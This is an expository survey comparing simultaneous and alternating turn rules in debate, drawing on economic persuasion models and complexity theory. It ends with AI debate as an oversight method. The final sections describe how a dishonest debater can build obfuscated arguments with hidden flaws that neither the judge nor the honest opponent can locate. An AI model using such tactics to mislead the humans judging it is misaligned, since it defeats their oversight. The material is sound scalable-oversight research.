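| Wednesday, Thursday or Friday | Monday |

Unequal arguments also change what debaters choose to say when no persuasion rule binds the audience. In *Effective Persuasion* (Chen and Olszewski, 2014), the first speaker should give precedence to the weaker argument, and the second should answer a weak argument weakly and a strong one strongly. This result assumes that speakers care more about losing ground with the audience than gaining it, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before.

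The three errors also depend on the ban on arguments against one's own side. If Alice may also admit that a particular day favours B, she has ten openings instead of five. Each of the ten three-day combinations can then have its own opening, and Glazer and Rubinstein describe a rule of this kind that produces no errors.

An even simpler error-free rule lets Alice make claims without proving them. She names three days that she says favour A, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them favours B. If A really has a majority, Alice can name three days that do favour A. Otherwise, any three days she names include at least one that favours B. Bob has to hear the list before choosing which day to report, because he would otherwise often pick one that Alice hadn't named, and the listener would be wrong in about 9.6 combinations on average instead of none.

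This method works for any odd number of aspects. With 1,001 reports, Alice would name 501 and Bob would still need to show only one. Alternating turns are therefore useful even with many more aspects than the model has. Glazer and Rubinstein left unproven claims out of their main result because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments relate.

A single speaker has much more trouble as the number of aspects grows. In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates (Preliminaries for a Combinatorial Exploration)*, Chevaleyre and Maudet studied this case and left alternating debates for later work. Suppose there are 21 aspects and the speaker can show three. Accepting any three favourable aspects would be almost useless, since nearly every speaker has three. The listener can instead divide the aspects into seven groups of three and ask for one group that is entirely favourable. Chevaleyre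 and Maudet report an error rate of 21% for this rule, although a direct count of the combinations gives about 27%.

A listener could also question a single speaker instead of bringing in an opponent. In *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, Sher (2014) compared rules for a single presentation of evidence with rules that allow a conversation, and concluded that the conversation can improve on the presentation only if the listener's questions are unpredictable, because a speaker who foresees a question can answer it from the start. An opponent's replies are useful even when they are predictable. Alice knows how Bob will answer each opening, but she can't stop him from showing a report that she would have withheld.

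### When one case takes longer to explain

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, every argument takes the same amount of time. Levy and Razin (2010), in *When do simple policies win?*, examined debates in which one policy is simple and the other takes longer to explain. The two debaters bid for slots of the listener's attention, and both pay their bids even if they lose. When slots are scarce, the simple policy has an advantage, which is greater when the debaters take turns.

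In Blanchenay's two-slot case, the simple policy needs one slot and the complex policy needs both. With alternating turns, the debater for the complex policy gains nothing by winning the first slot, because both debaters would then compete for the second on equal terms and bid so much that neither could expect a profit. The debater for the complex policy therefore never bids, and the simple policy always wins. With simultaneous turns, the debater for the simple policy bids on one slot chosen at random, while the other has to bid on both, and the simple policy wins three quarters of the time.

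Neither policy is correct in this model, so the model doesn't measure errors. But if the complex policy were better, the listener would choose it a quarter of the time after simultaneous turns and never after alternating ones. The result also depends on the assumption that each debater would rather see the opponent's policy chosen than none. Without that assumption, the debater for the complex policy would keep bidding in the second round to block the simple one.

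With more than three slots, the result can reverse. If the listener is likely enough to prefer the complex policy after understanding both, the complex policy wins more often than the simple one under either turn rule, and its win rate is higher with alternating turns than with simultaneous ones.

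## Does moving together bring out more evidence?

When experts can reveal as much evidence as they like, they usually reveal at least as much when they speak simultaneously as when they speak one after another. An expert who speaks first may withhold evidence because revealing it would prompt the next expert to reveal even more. This matters only if the experts have some interest in common. In a zero-sum game, both turn rules lead to the same result.

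### Five versions of a report

*Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2019) studies experts who all know the same facts and decide how much to tell a listener. In the basic model, the facts come in a fixed order and only the largest disclosure counts. Experts can add to what others reveal but can't take anything back. The listener always wants more disclosure, while each expert may prefer any amount.

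One of their examples has five levels of disclosure. We can think of them as five versions of a report, each containing everything in the version before. The two experts, Alice and Bob, rank the versions differently:

| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

If both experts hand in a version at the same time, the listener gets version 5, although both rank it fourth. At every lower version, one of them would rather reveal more. Alice prefers 2 to 1, Bob prefers 3 to 2, Alice prefers 4 to 3, and Bob prefers 5 to 4.

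Suppose Alice goes first. If she hands over version 2, her favourite, Bob responds with version 3, which she likes least. If she hands over version 4, he responds with version 5. But if she hands over version 1, he adds nothing, because version 1 is his favourite. She therefore chooses version 1, and the listener learns as little as possible. If Bob goes first, he chooses version 2 by the same reasoning.

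The listener can do better by promising in advance when to stop asking:

| How the listener consults the experts | Version the listener gets |
|---|---|
| Both at once | 5 |
| Alice, then Bob | 1 |
| Bob, then Alice | 2 |
| Alice, then Bob unless she has handed over at least version 4 | 4 |
| Alice, then Bob, then Alice again unless Bob has handed over version 3 | 5 |

In the last row, Bob would respond to any of the first three versions with version 3, knowing that the listener will then stop. Alice wants to avoid version 3, so she starts with version 4 or 5. If she starts with version 4, Bob responds with version 5.

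### Why experts may not reveal everything

Simultaneous turns work less well when both experts would prefer to reveal nothing. Both revealing everything is still an equilibrium, because neither can undo the other's disclosure by staying silent. But this equilibrium isn't very plausible, because silence never leaves an expert worse off, and it leaves both better off if the other is silent too.

Hu and Sobel therefore eliminate every strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, and repeat this with the remaining strategies. If no expert is indifferent between two levels of disclosure, the process leaves a single outcome, the lowest level that every expert prefers to all higher ones. With Alice and Bob's rankings, that level is version 5. If both would rather reveal nothing, the outcome is no disclosure.

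A listener who can choose the order, return to an expert and promise to stop can always get this same amount from a sequence, but never more. If experts are indifferent between some levels, or if the facts concern several separate issues, the equivalence can fail and either turn rule may do better. In the example where a sequence does better, the first expert reveals a lot only because the second, who is indifferent, might otherwise respond in a way the first dislikes.

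Designing the right sequence requires detailed knowledge of the experts' preferences, while simultaneous turns work the same way whatever those preferences are. But a sequence can require consulting fewer experts, because the first may already reveal everything the others would have.

The prediction also assumes that experts can reason many steps ahead. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, note that participants in laboratory experiments have often revealed less than theory predicts. They regard sequential decisions as one way to reduce the reasoning required. Hu and Sobel's model leaves out this possible advantage of sequences.

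### Choosing what a test will show

In models of Bayesian persuasion, experts don't know the answer themselves. They choose tests, and the listener sees the results. An expert can't falsify a result but can choose a test that reveals only part of the truth.

Suppose a listener believes that a medicine has an 80% chance of working. An expert could choose a test that confirms half of the medicines that work and gives an unclear result for all others. The test has a 40% chance of confirming this medicine and a 60% chance of giving an unclear result, which would lower the listener's confidence to 0.4/0.6, or about 67%.

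*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) models several experts who choose tests simultaneously. As in Hu and Sobel's model, experts can add to the information others provide but can't reduce it. An outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no expert would gain on average from a further test at any belief the listener might end up with.

Once the listener knows the truth, a further test changes nothing, so with two or more experts, full revelation is always an equilibrium, even if all the experts would prefer to reveal nothing. Adding another expert can rule out some other equilibria but never full revelation.

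### Leaving the next expert nothing to add

Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, study the same kind of competition when experts choose their tests in turn and see the tests chosen before theirs. They prove that any equilibrium outcome can also arise with the first expert providing all the information, by choosing a test that gives the later experts no reason to add anything.

In one of their examples, two experts have different preferences about what the listener should believe. Applied to the medicine, with Alice and Bob as the experts, it works as follows:

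1. If Alice were the only expert, she would choose a test that leaves the listener either 50% confident or certain that the medicine works.
2. If Bob moves after her, he won't leave the listener at 50%. He will add a test that moves the listener to either 0% or 67%.
3. Alice would rather leave the listener at 67% or 100% from the start. Bob has no reason to add anything at either belief, so she chooses the test described above, which confirms half of the medicines that work.

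If both choose at once, this outcome isn't an equilibrium. At 67%, Alice would gain from a further test that moves the listener to 50% or 100%, because Bob could no longer respond. But Bob would gain from a further test at 50%, so the only equilibrium is full revelation.

| Who chooses a test | Listener's confidence that the medicine works |
|---|---|
| Alice alone | 50% with probability 0.4, 100% with probability 0.6 |
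| Alice, then Bob | 67% with probability 0.6, 100% with probability 0.4 |
| Bob, then Alice | 0% with probability 0.2, 100% with probability 0.8 |
| Both at once | 0% with probability 0.2, 100% with probability 0.8 |

The listener learns less by consulting Alice and then Bob than by consulting Alice alone. If Bob goes first, the listener learns the whole truth, because Alice would respond to any partial disclosure by Bob with a test that gives him the worst possible result.

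### Is a sequence never more informative?

Li and Norman conclude that sequential turns can't be more informative than simultaneous ones. When experts move simultaneously, an outcome is unstable if any expert would gain from another test. When they move in sequence, it is unstable only if an expert would gain from another test that later experts would not add to. Fewer tests meet this condition, so some partial disclosures can survive in a sequence but not under simultaneous turns.

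Simultaneous turns aren't always more informative. When Bob goes first in the example, both turn rules reveal everything. Li and Norman's proof that simultaneous turns are always at least as informative covers only two possible states of the world, such as a medicine that works or doesn't. With more states, each turn rule may reveal something that the other leaves hidden, so that neither outcome is more informative overall.

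The proof also assumes that experts aren't indifferent at crucial points, don't choose tests at random under simultaneous turns, and can link their tests to each other's however they like. The last assumption is strong, because it allows Alice to add information exactly when Bob's test gives an unclear result, although she hasn't seen that result. If the tests are independent, she can't do this, and Li and Norman show that a sequence can then be more informative than simultaneous turns. The same can happen if experts choose their tests at random. Debaters in a simultaneous round have a similar problem when they can't predict what the other will say, so the theorem gives only weak support for using simultaneous turns in real debates. Gentzkow and Kamenica have a related result that adding experts never reduces the information revealed, and Norman reports in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple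 senders* that simultaneous moves, linked tests and the absence of random choice are all necessary for it.

Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested part of this theory in the laboratory. Two competing experts who moved in sequence revealed more in total than a single expert did. This supports the use of competition, but the comparison did not test different turn rules.

The last expert in a sequence still benefits from the order. Li and Norman show that this expert prefers moving in sequence to moving together whenever one turn rule is more informative than the other, because they can always add to what the others have revealed.

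### When the experts are complete opponents

In these models, the turn rule doesn't affect the result of a zero-sum debate. Each side can guarantee itself what it would get from a fully informed listener by revealing everything. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than this, whoever speaks first. If Bob's ranking of the five versions were the exact reverse of Alice's, the listener would get version 5 under both turn rules. Taking turns reveals less in the earlier examples because both experts would rather hide some of the same facts.

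But the scoring rule matters. Suppose the listener is 70% confident that Alice is right, and a further test could settle the question. If the listener picks whoever is more likely to be right, Alice is sure to win without the test, but Bob has a 30% chance with it, so he will ask for it. If each debater instead receives a reward equal to the listener's confidence in their side, Alice expects 0.7 and Bob 0.3 with or without the test. Neither has a reason to reveal anything, and Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that every outcome is then an equilibrium. This reasoning applies to debaters who don't yet know the test result. A debater who knows the evidence is favourable would gain by showing it under either scoring rule.

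Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the listener can process any amount of information without effort, so nobody can hide a good argument among useless ones. Real judges may not be able to do this, as Kenton and colleagues found with their long-winded critic.

### Statements nobody can check

"Cheap talk" is economists' term for statements that are free to make and impossible to verify. With cheap talk, simultaneous turns can help by preventing experts from coordinating on an exaggeration.

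Suppose a project needs a budget of 3 million, and two experts who know this, Alice and Bob, would both like the listener to grant 4 million. The listener asks both at once and follows the lower figure if they disagree. If one expert says 3 million, the other gains nothing by saying 4 million and would only reduce the budget by naming a lower figure, so telling the truth is an equilibrium. But if Alice speaks first, she can say 4 million, and Bob will say the same. The listener can then no longer trust the figure just because both experts agree on it.

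Hu and Sobel cite a general result by the economists Krishna and Morgan. When experts report simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which the listener learns the truth, but there may be no such equilibrium when they report in sequence. Li and Norman note that other studies of cheap talk also find truthful equilibria under weaker conditions when experts speak simultaneously.

An expert's concern for reputation can have a similar effect. Suppose Alice's private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time and Bob's 60% of the time, independently of each other, and both want to be proved right. Both initially think "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If Alice says "yes" and Bob's evidence points to "no", "yes" is still about 61% likely, so Bob says "yes" too. He would have said the same if his evidence had agreed with hers, so the listener learns nothing from his answer.

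If both speak at once, each reports their own evidence. The listener can then be about 78% confident in their answer when they agree, but only 61% in Alice's when they disagree. Letting Bob speak first works equally well here, because Alice's evidence is strong enough for her to contradict him. Speaking in order from least to best informed can therefore preserve information that the reverse order would lose.

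None of this helps when two debaters are complete opponents and the listener has to pick one of them. Suppose both normally tell the truth, but one day each claims to be right. If the listener would side with one of them, that debater gains by making this claim whenever they are wrong. If the listener would toss a coin, both have a reason to lie. So the debaters need evidence that the listener can check.

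### Why scarce time can favour a sequence

Glazer and Rubinstein found that alternating turns led to the fewest errors when two debaters had time for only two arguments. Their model differs from the others in what is scarce, what the speakers can prove and who makes a commitment:

| Model | What is scarce | What speakers can prove | Who commits to what | Which turn rule does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
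| Two arguments in total | Speaking time | Each report they show | The listener announces which replies will win | Alternating |
| Disclosure of facts | Nothing | Everything they disclose | The listener may promise an order and a stopping point | Simultaneous, unless the sequence is well designed |
| Choice of tests | Nothing | The result of every test | Experts commit to tests before seeing the results | Simultaneous or neither, under Li and Norman's assumptions |
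| Cheap talk | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody has to commit to anything | Often simultaneous, if the experts share some interests |

When time is short, a debater who has heard the opponent can choose the most relevant reply. In the example with five reports on television channels, the listener can also infer from Bob's choice of reply which reports he doesn't have. If each debater had time to show every favourable report, the listener would see all five whether the debaters moved together or in turn, so hearing the opponent first would bring out nothing new.

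Li and Norman's model has no limit on what an expert can reveal in one turn, so extra rounds of rebuttal add almost nothing. An expert who moves twice could have disclosed everything in the second turn. The only exception is an additional opening move, which can sometimes help because the first expert may be able to choose among several outcomes that the others would leave alone. Li and Norman suggest that courts and debates allow repeated rebuttals because a single argument can convey a limited amount of information, or because the speakers know different things.

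The listener's commitment can also matter more than the turn rule. In the example with five versions of a report, when Alice goes first, the listener's promise about when to stop raises the result from version 1 to version 4, and allowing her a second turn raises it to version 5.

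## How hard a question can each turn rule settle?

Complexity theorists compare debate formats by replacing the judge with a fast algorithm and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. In this setting, alternating debates with more turns can settle harder questions. A single simultaneous round seems to settle fewer questions than a debate in which each side makes one statement in turn. In the most powerful format, the judge questions the debaters separately and neither learns what the other has said.

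### Fast judges and classes of problems

Every question here has a yes-or-no answer, with Alice arguing for yes and Bob for no. An algorithm counts as fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. A complexity class is the set of problems that some kind of algorithm can solve within a given limit.

| Class | What it contains | Example |
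|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a fast algorithm can solve | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Problems where every yes has a proof that a fast algorithm can check | Is there a route through these towns shorter than 900 km? |
| PSPACE | Problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in Go with a limit on turns? |
| EXP | Problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps for a question of n bits | Can White force a win in chess on an n × n board with no limit on moves? |

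Irving and colleagues compare P to training an AI system on answers people can produce, and NP to training it on ratings of answers people can check but not produce.

Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, but they have not proved that any two adjacent classes in the table differ. The claim that one format can settle harder questions than another therefore usually rests on the widely shared belief that their classes are different.

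### Adding turns to an alternating debate

Suppose a city wants to know whether it can place its fire stations so that engines reach every house in 15 minutes, no matter which tenth of the roads floods close. Alice proposes a placement, and Bob names the roads to close. The judge only has to measure the remaining routes, which is fast. Alice can win by proposing a good placement if one exists, and otherwise Bob can defeat whatever she proposes.

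Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge picks Alice after question q, her statement x and Bob's reply y, and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The answer is yes exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂P. A third turn would let Alice respond to the floods, for example with a plan for sending engines to several fires at once, and change the formula to ∃x ∀y ∃z. Each further turn adds one quantifier (∃ or ∀) and moves the debate one level up the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP.

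If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, alternating debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. It can't settle problems outside PSPACE because an algorithm can play through all possible debates one at a time, storing only the current debate and the best result so far at each turn. This takes a very long time but little memory.

Debate can settle any question in PSPACE because each challenge halves the part of the computation in dispute. For example, a computer with 1,000 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so it either finishes within that many steps or repeats itself forever. Alice states what the memory contains at the end of the computation and halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice states the memory at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about 1,000 challenges, they disagree about a single step, which the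 judge can check.

### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. At each turn she has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob disputes |
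|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 8, 1 for 9 | 9 |

Alice ends up claiming that 9 is prime. The judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3, so Bob wins. If a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its two halves must be wrong, so Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice had given the correct total, six, she could have given true counts all the way down, and Bob would have lost whichever halves he disputed.

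The judge checks a few additions and tests one number. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰ of them), Bob needs only 100 challenges. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵.

The method requires Bob to hear each split before he responds. If he had to choose a half at the same moment as Alice split her count, she could pick one of the ten non-primes from 0 to 15 at random and place her false count there. Bob would have to guess which halves contained that number, and his chance of winning would be at most one in ten. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, it would be less than one in 10³⁰. A simultaneous debate can avoid this if its rules let Bob send an empty message and challenge each split one round later, but the debaters are then effectively alternating.

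### One simultaneous round

A single simultaneous round can still settle some problems that seem to be harder than NP. Suppose the question is whether the shortest route through a set of towns is an even number of kilometres long. Alice and Bob each submit a route. The judge discards any route that misses a town, takes the shorter of the two, and picks Alice if its length is even and Bob if it is odd. If the shortest route is 842 km, Alice wins by submitting it, because Bob can't submit a shorter one. Bob wins the same way if it is 841 km. Without Bob, Alice could show the judge an 842 km route, but she couldn't easily prove that no shorter one exists.

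The class of problems that one simultaneous round can settle in this way is S₂P, or symmetric alternation. Ghosh and Watrous (2020), in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*, credit it to work by Canetti in 1996 and by Russell and Sundaram in 1998. Whichever side is right must have a single statement that wins against everything the other side could say. The difference from a two-turn alternating debate appears only when Bob is right:

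| Format | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Alice speaks, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | ∀x ∃y H(q, x, y) = 0 |
| Both speak at once | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | ∃y ∀x H(q, x, y) = 0 |

In the first row, Bob needs a winning reply to each statement and can use a different one each time, while in the second row a single reply has to beat every statement. Such a reply would also win the alternating debate, but Bob can have a winning reply to each statement without having one that beats them all. In the alternating fire station debate, Bob chooses which roads to close after seeing Alice's placement. If they spoke simultaneously, he would have to name one set of closures that defeats every possible placement, and usually no such set exists.

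The stricter requirement makes the order of moves irrelevant. If one side has a statement that beats every opposing statement, it wins whether it speaks first, second or at the same time. The values F, V and S in the minimax inequality are then all 0 or all 1. S₂P therefore contains exactly the problems for which some fast judge makes order irrelevant in a debate of one statement each.

S₂P therefore lies inside both Σ₂P and Π₂P, the corresponding class for debates in which Bob speaks first. S₂P contains NP, because the judge can ignore Bob and check Alice's proof. It also contains coNP, the class where every "no" answer has a proof, because the judge can ignore Alice and check Bob's.

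Two narrower bounds are known. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, give new proofs of both:

- Russell and Sundaram showed that S₂P contains MA, the class of problems where a yes has a proof that a fast algorithm can check with the help of coin tosses.
- Cai showed in 2007 that S₂P lies inside ZPP^NP. This class allows a fast algorithm to toss coins and consult an oracle, an imaginary helper that instantly answers any question in NP. The algorithm may occasionally fail to answer, but it never answers wrongly.

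Nobody has proved that one simultaneous round settles fewer problems than two alternating turns. But if one simultaneous round could settle everything in Σ₂P, then Σ₂P would lie inside Π₂P, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Debates with any fixed number of alternating turns could then settle only the problems that two turns can. Most theorists consider this collapse very unlikely.

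### When the debaters and the judge toss coins

So far, the side that is right has had to win for certain with one statement. In a one-turn refereed game, that side only has to win with high probability, say two thirds. Alice and Bob each send the judge one message, which they may choose at random, and the judge may also toss coins.

Ghosh and Watrous report that these games settle exactly the problems in S₂P, so the coin tosses don't expand the set of problems the games can settle. The reason is that a player in a large zero-sum game always has a nearly optimal mixed strategy that draws with equal odds from a short list of moves, as Lipton and Young (2002) prove in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*. If each message has 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, but a list of about 35,000 is enough to come within 0.1 of the best possible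 result.

A debater can therefore submit the whole list as one longer statement instead of drawing one message from it. The judge compares every message on Alice's list with every message on Bob's and picks whoever wins more often. In the earlier example with two pieces of evidence and two rebuttals, an honest debater who submits both pieces has an average 0.65 chance of winning against either rebuttal or any mixture of them, so the pair is a statement that beats anything the opponent can submit.

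Simultaneous statements can also give the judge fair coin tosses. Fortnow and colleagues use them to prove that S₂P contains MA. Alice submits a proof and a string of bits, and Bob submits another string. The judge compares the two strings bit by bit, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and uses the result as its coin tosses. If either debater chooses their string at random, the result is random whatever the other does. In an alternating debate, the second speaker would know the first string and could choose the judge's coin tosses.

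### Approximate and exact values

If someone writes out the whole table of a zero-sum game, a fast algorithm can find its value. In a debate with 1,000-bit messages, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows and as many columns. Theorists call such a game succinct when a short program, such as the judge, can compute any single entry. How hard it is to find the value of a succinct game depends on the precision required:

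| Precision | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Within a fixed amount, such as 0.1 | As hard as the hardest problems in S₂P, and possible in ZPP^NP |
| Within a fixed percentage, such as 50% of the true value | Possible in PSPACE, but not in Σ₂P unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses |
| Exact | As hard as the hardest problems in EXP |

The first two results are from Fortnow and colleagues, who credit the third to Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995). The algorithm in the first row also finds short lists of moves that are nearly optimal for each player.

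The exact value is much harder to find than an estimate because it can depend on tiny differences. Fortnow and colleagues construct a game in which one player has to describe a computation by spreading their choices evenly over its m parts. If the computation's output is true, the player can avoid a loss. If it is false, they have to misreport something, but they can limit the loss to 1/m. For a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ parts, that is less than 10⁻³⁰. Anyone who finds the exact value therefore learns the computation's output, but an estimate to within 0.1 is too coarse to tell the two cases apart.

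Estimating a debater's chance of winning to within a percentage of its true value is hard for a similar reason. Suppose Bob states a problem and Alice, without having heard it, has to guess its solution, a string of 1,000 bits. If every problem Bob can state has a solution, she can guess at random and win with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but if some problem has no solution, Bob can state that one and her chance is zero. Anyone who can estimate her chance to within 50% of its true value can therefore determine whether every problem has a solution.

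The first row is the relevant one for judging debates, because a verdict only has to identify the side with the clearly better case. Detecting an advantage of 10⁻³⁰ from the results of repeated debates would take around 10⁶⁰ debates.

### Questioning the debaters in private

In a two-turn refereed game, the judge sends each debater a private question. Each then answers without seeing the other's question or answer, and the judge decides. *Short Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) reports that Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that this format settles exactly the problems in PSPACE. Two turns with private questions therefore settle the same problems as an alternating debate with any polynomial number of turns. Feige and Kilian call the format "one-round", and Ghosh and Watrous warn against confusing it with the one-turn game, in which the judge asks nothing.

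Refereed games with polynomially many rounds of private questions settle exactly the problems in EXP. The halving method from the alternating debate doesn't work here, because an algorithm for a problem in EXP can use exponentially much memory. If the memory has 2¹⁰⁰ cells, Alice can't state its contents at the midpoint. Feige and Kilian solved this problem with a form of arithmetization, which turns claims about a computation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so the judge can expose a false equation by testing it at a random point.

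Refereed games can't settle any question outside EXP. In 1992, Koller and Megiddo found an algorithm that solves two-player games with hidden information in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every way the game could go. A refereed game's tree is at most exponentially large, so the algorithm solves the game in exponential time.

A judge who can toss coins and question a single untrustworthy expert over many rounds can also settle every problem in PSPACE, so an opponent isn't always necessary. But Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, notes that a single expert can't do this in two turns unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Adding an opponent therefore makes the questioning much shorter, or lets the judge settle problems in EXP if the questioning continues for many rounds. In a 2013 revision of the paper, Gutoski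 still listed the power of games with a fixed number of turns, three or more, as an open question.

The zero-sum rule may limit refereed games too. One debater has to win, so, as Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017) note in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, the judge can't reward both for agreeing on the truth. In their alternative, the judge asks Alice whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that linked points always differ. She gets $1 for saying no. If she says yes, she has to provide a colouring, which Bob inspects. If it is correct, he gets $1 for approving it and Alice gets $2. If it contains a mistake, he gets $2 for pointing it out and she gets nothing. Both earn the most by being honest, and the judge only has to look at the two points Bob names to confirm a mistake. Protocols with private messages and payments like these can settle every question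 that refereed games can, and probably more.

### Why the extra power comes from hidden information

Refereed games are powerful because of the judge's questions, rather than because the debaters answer simultaneously. The debaters also answer simultaneously in the one-turn game, which reaches only S₂P. The two-turn game adds just the judge's questions, and these help only if they are secret.

If the judge reads both questions aloud and keeps nothing secret, the debaters play an ordinary one-turn game for each pair of questions, and the algorithm of Fortnow and colleagues can estimate that game's value. A fast randomized algorithm with an NP oracle could then determine which side is right by sampling pairs of questions and averaging the values. The format would therefore stay inside the polynomial hierarchy instead of reaching PSPACE.

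Secrecy helps because a liar who knows what the judge will check can lie about something else. If the judge will check one of Alice's two claims and she knows which, she can safely lie in the other. If she doesn't know, the judge catches half of such lies.

Many simultaneous rounds don't go beyond PSPACE either, as long as both debaters read everything after each round. An algorithm can then solve the debate backwards as a series of matrix games, as described earlier, and it needs little memory to do so:

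1. By Lipton and Young's theorem, each debater has a nearly optimal strategy for each matrix game that fits on a short list.
2. The algorithm can estimate the value of a game by trying every such list for Alice against every statement Bob could make. This takes exponential time, but the algorithm has to remember only the best result so far.
3. Instead of storing the values of later games, the algorithm recalculates each one when it needs it. Every round then adds only a modest amount of memory.
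4. The errors add up, but they can be kept small. With 100 rounds and an error of 0.001 in each, the total is at most 0.1, which is small enough to tell a value of two thirds from one of one third.

This method fails when messages are private, because the algorithm can't treat each round as a separate game. What Alice should say in a later round depends on what Bob may have heard and answered in secret.

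Long public debates can settle the same problems under either turn rule, namely those in PSPACE. In this theory, the turn rule matters only when the number of rounds is fixed and small. The results on private questioning don't apply to most experiments with AI debaters, because both sides read the full transcript.

### Human judges and real debaters

The theorems show that for each problem someone can choose a judge that makes honest debaters win, but a human judge has beliefs and habits that nobody chose. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

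A human judge may reject a correct argument because it rests on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. This can't happen in the prime-counting debate, because the judge needs no opinion about how many primes there are. Irving and colleagues suspect that debate would work with judges above some threshold of competence, but whether people reach that threshold is an open question.

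Judges might also have to check reasoning about concepts they don't understand. In an example from Irving and colleagues, debaters narrow a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long down to a single inference. They agree that a certain mathematical object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that there is only one of each. A judge who has never heard these terms can still conclude that there is only one such object. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

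The halving method also has trouble with chance. Suppose Alice has to report a typical outcome of 100 coin tosses and reports 100 heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a false step, although the probability of getting all heads is less than 10⁻³⁰. With coins, Bob could object that there are far too many heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that every random process has a similar statistic that would expose a false report. A debate could fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but they think real AI systems probably couldn't learn to play that version.

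Even simple statistics need several turns. To dispute the average of a million measurements by repeatedly halving the data, the debaters need about 20 challenges, and at each one they must describe a subset of the data in terms the judge understands.

Finally, the theorems assume that the debaters can calculate anything. The honest Alice has to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and Bob has to know which half of a false count is wrong. A debater with limited computing power may be unable to find the error.

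## Why do some protocols give the debaters different jobs?

Two debaters can both know that an argument is wrong without either being able to find the mistake. A dishonest debater can construct such arguments deliberately, so an honest one may lose to an opponent of equal ability. Some newer protocols therefore give the debaters different jobs. Alice still defends an answer, but instead of having to find the mistake in her argument, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true or checks how easily a few errors could overturn the whole.

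### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had asked people to debate physics questions under the rules of Irving and colleagues, and had improved the rules to stop dishonest debaters from evading questions or changing what their words meant. A dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument under the improved rules.

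One of their examples concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers from 2 to the square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ranges does, but not which.

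This is the halving method from the prime-counting debate, where Bob could always dispute the half with the wrong count. Here he has to guess which half contains the factor, and it takes about 1,000 guesses to get down to a single number. His chance of reaching the factor is roughly one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge how hard it is to find factors. The physics debates worried them more. For every question they studied, they could construct an obfuscated argument that looked no different from an honest one. To build one, the liar argues for a claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then adds more claims of the same kind. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one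 in a thousand. But neither the liar nor an equally able opponent knows which ones are false.

Honest arguments can look just as suspicious. Barnes and Christiano drew up one that already had around 30 steps when it was less than half complete. A liar can respond to such an argument by saying there must be a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or not, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't.

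They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a false one. The argument has to be short enough to check, or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps are wrong. Debaters limited to fast algorithms could then settle only problems in the complexity class MA, instead of everything in PSPACE.

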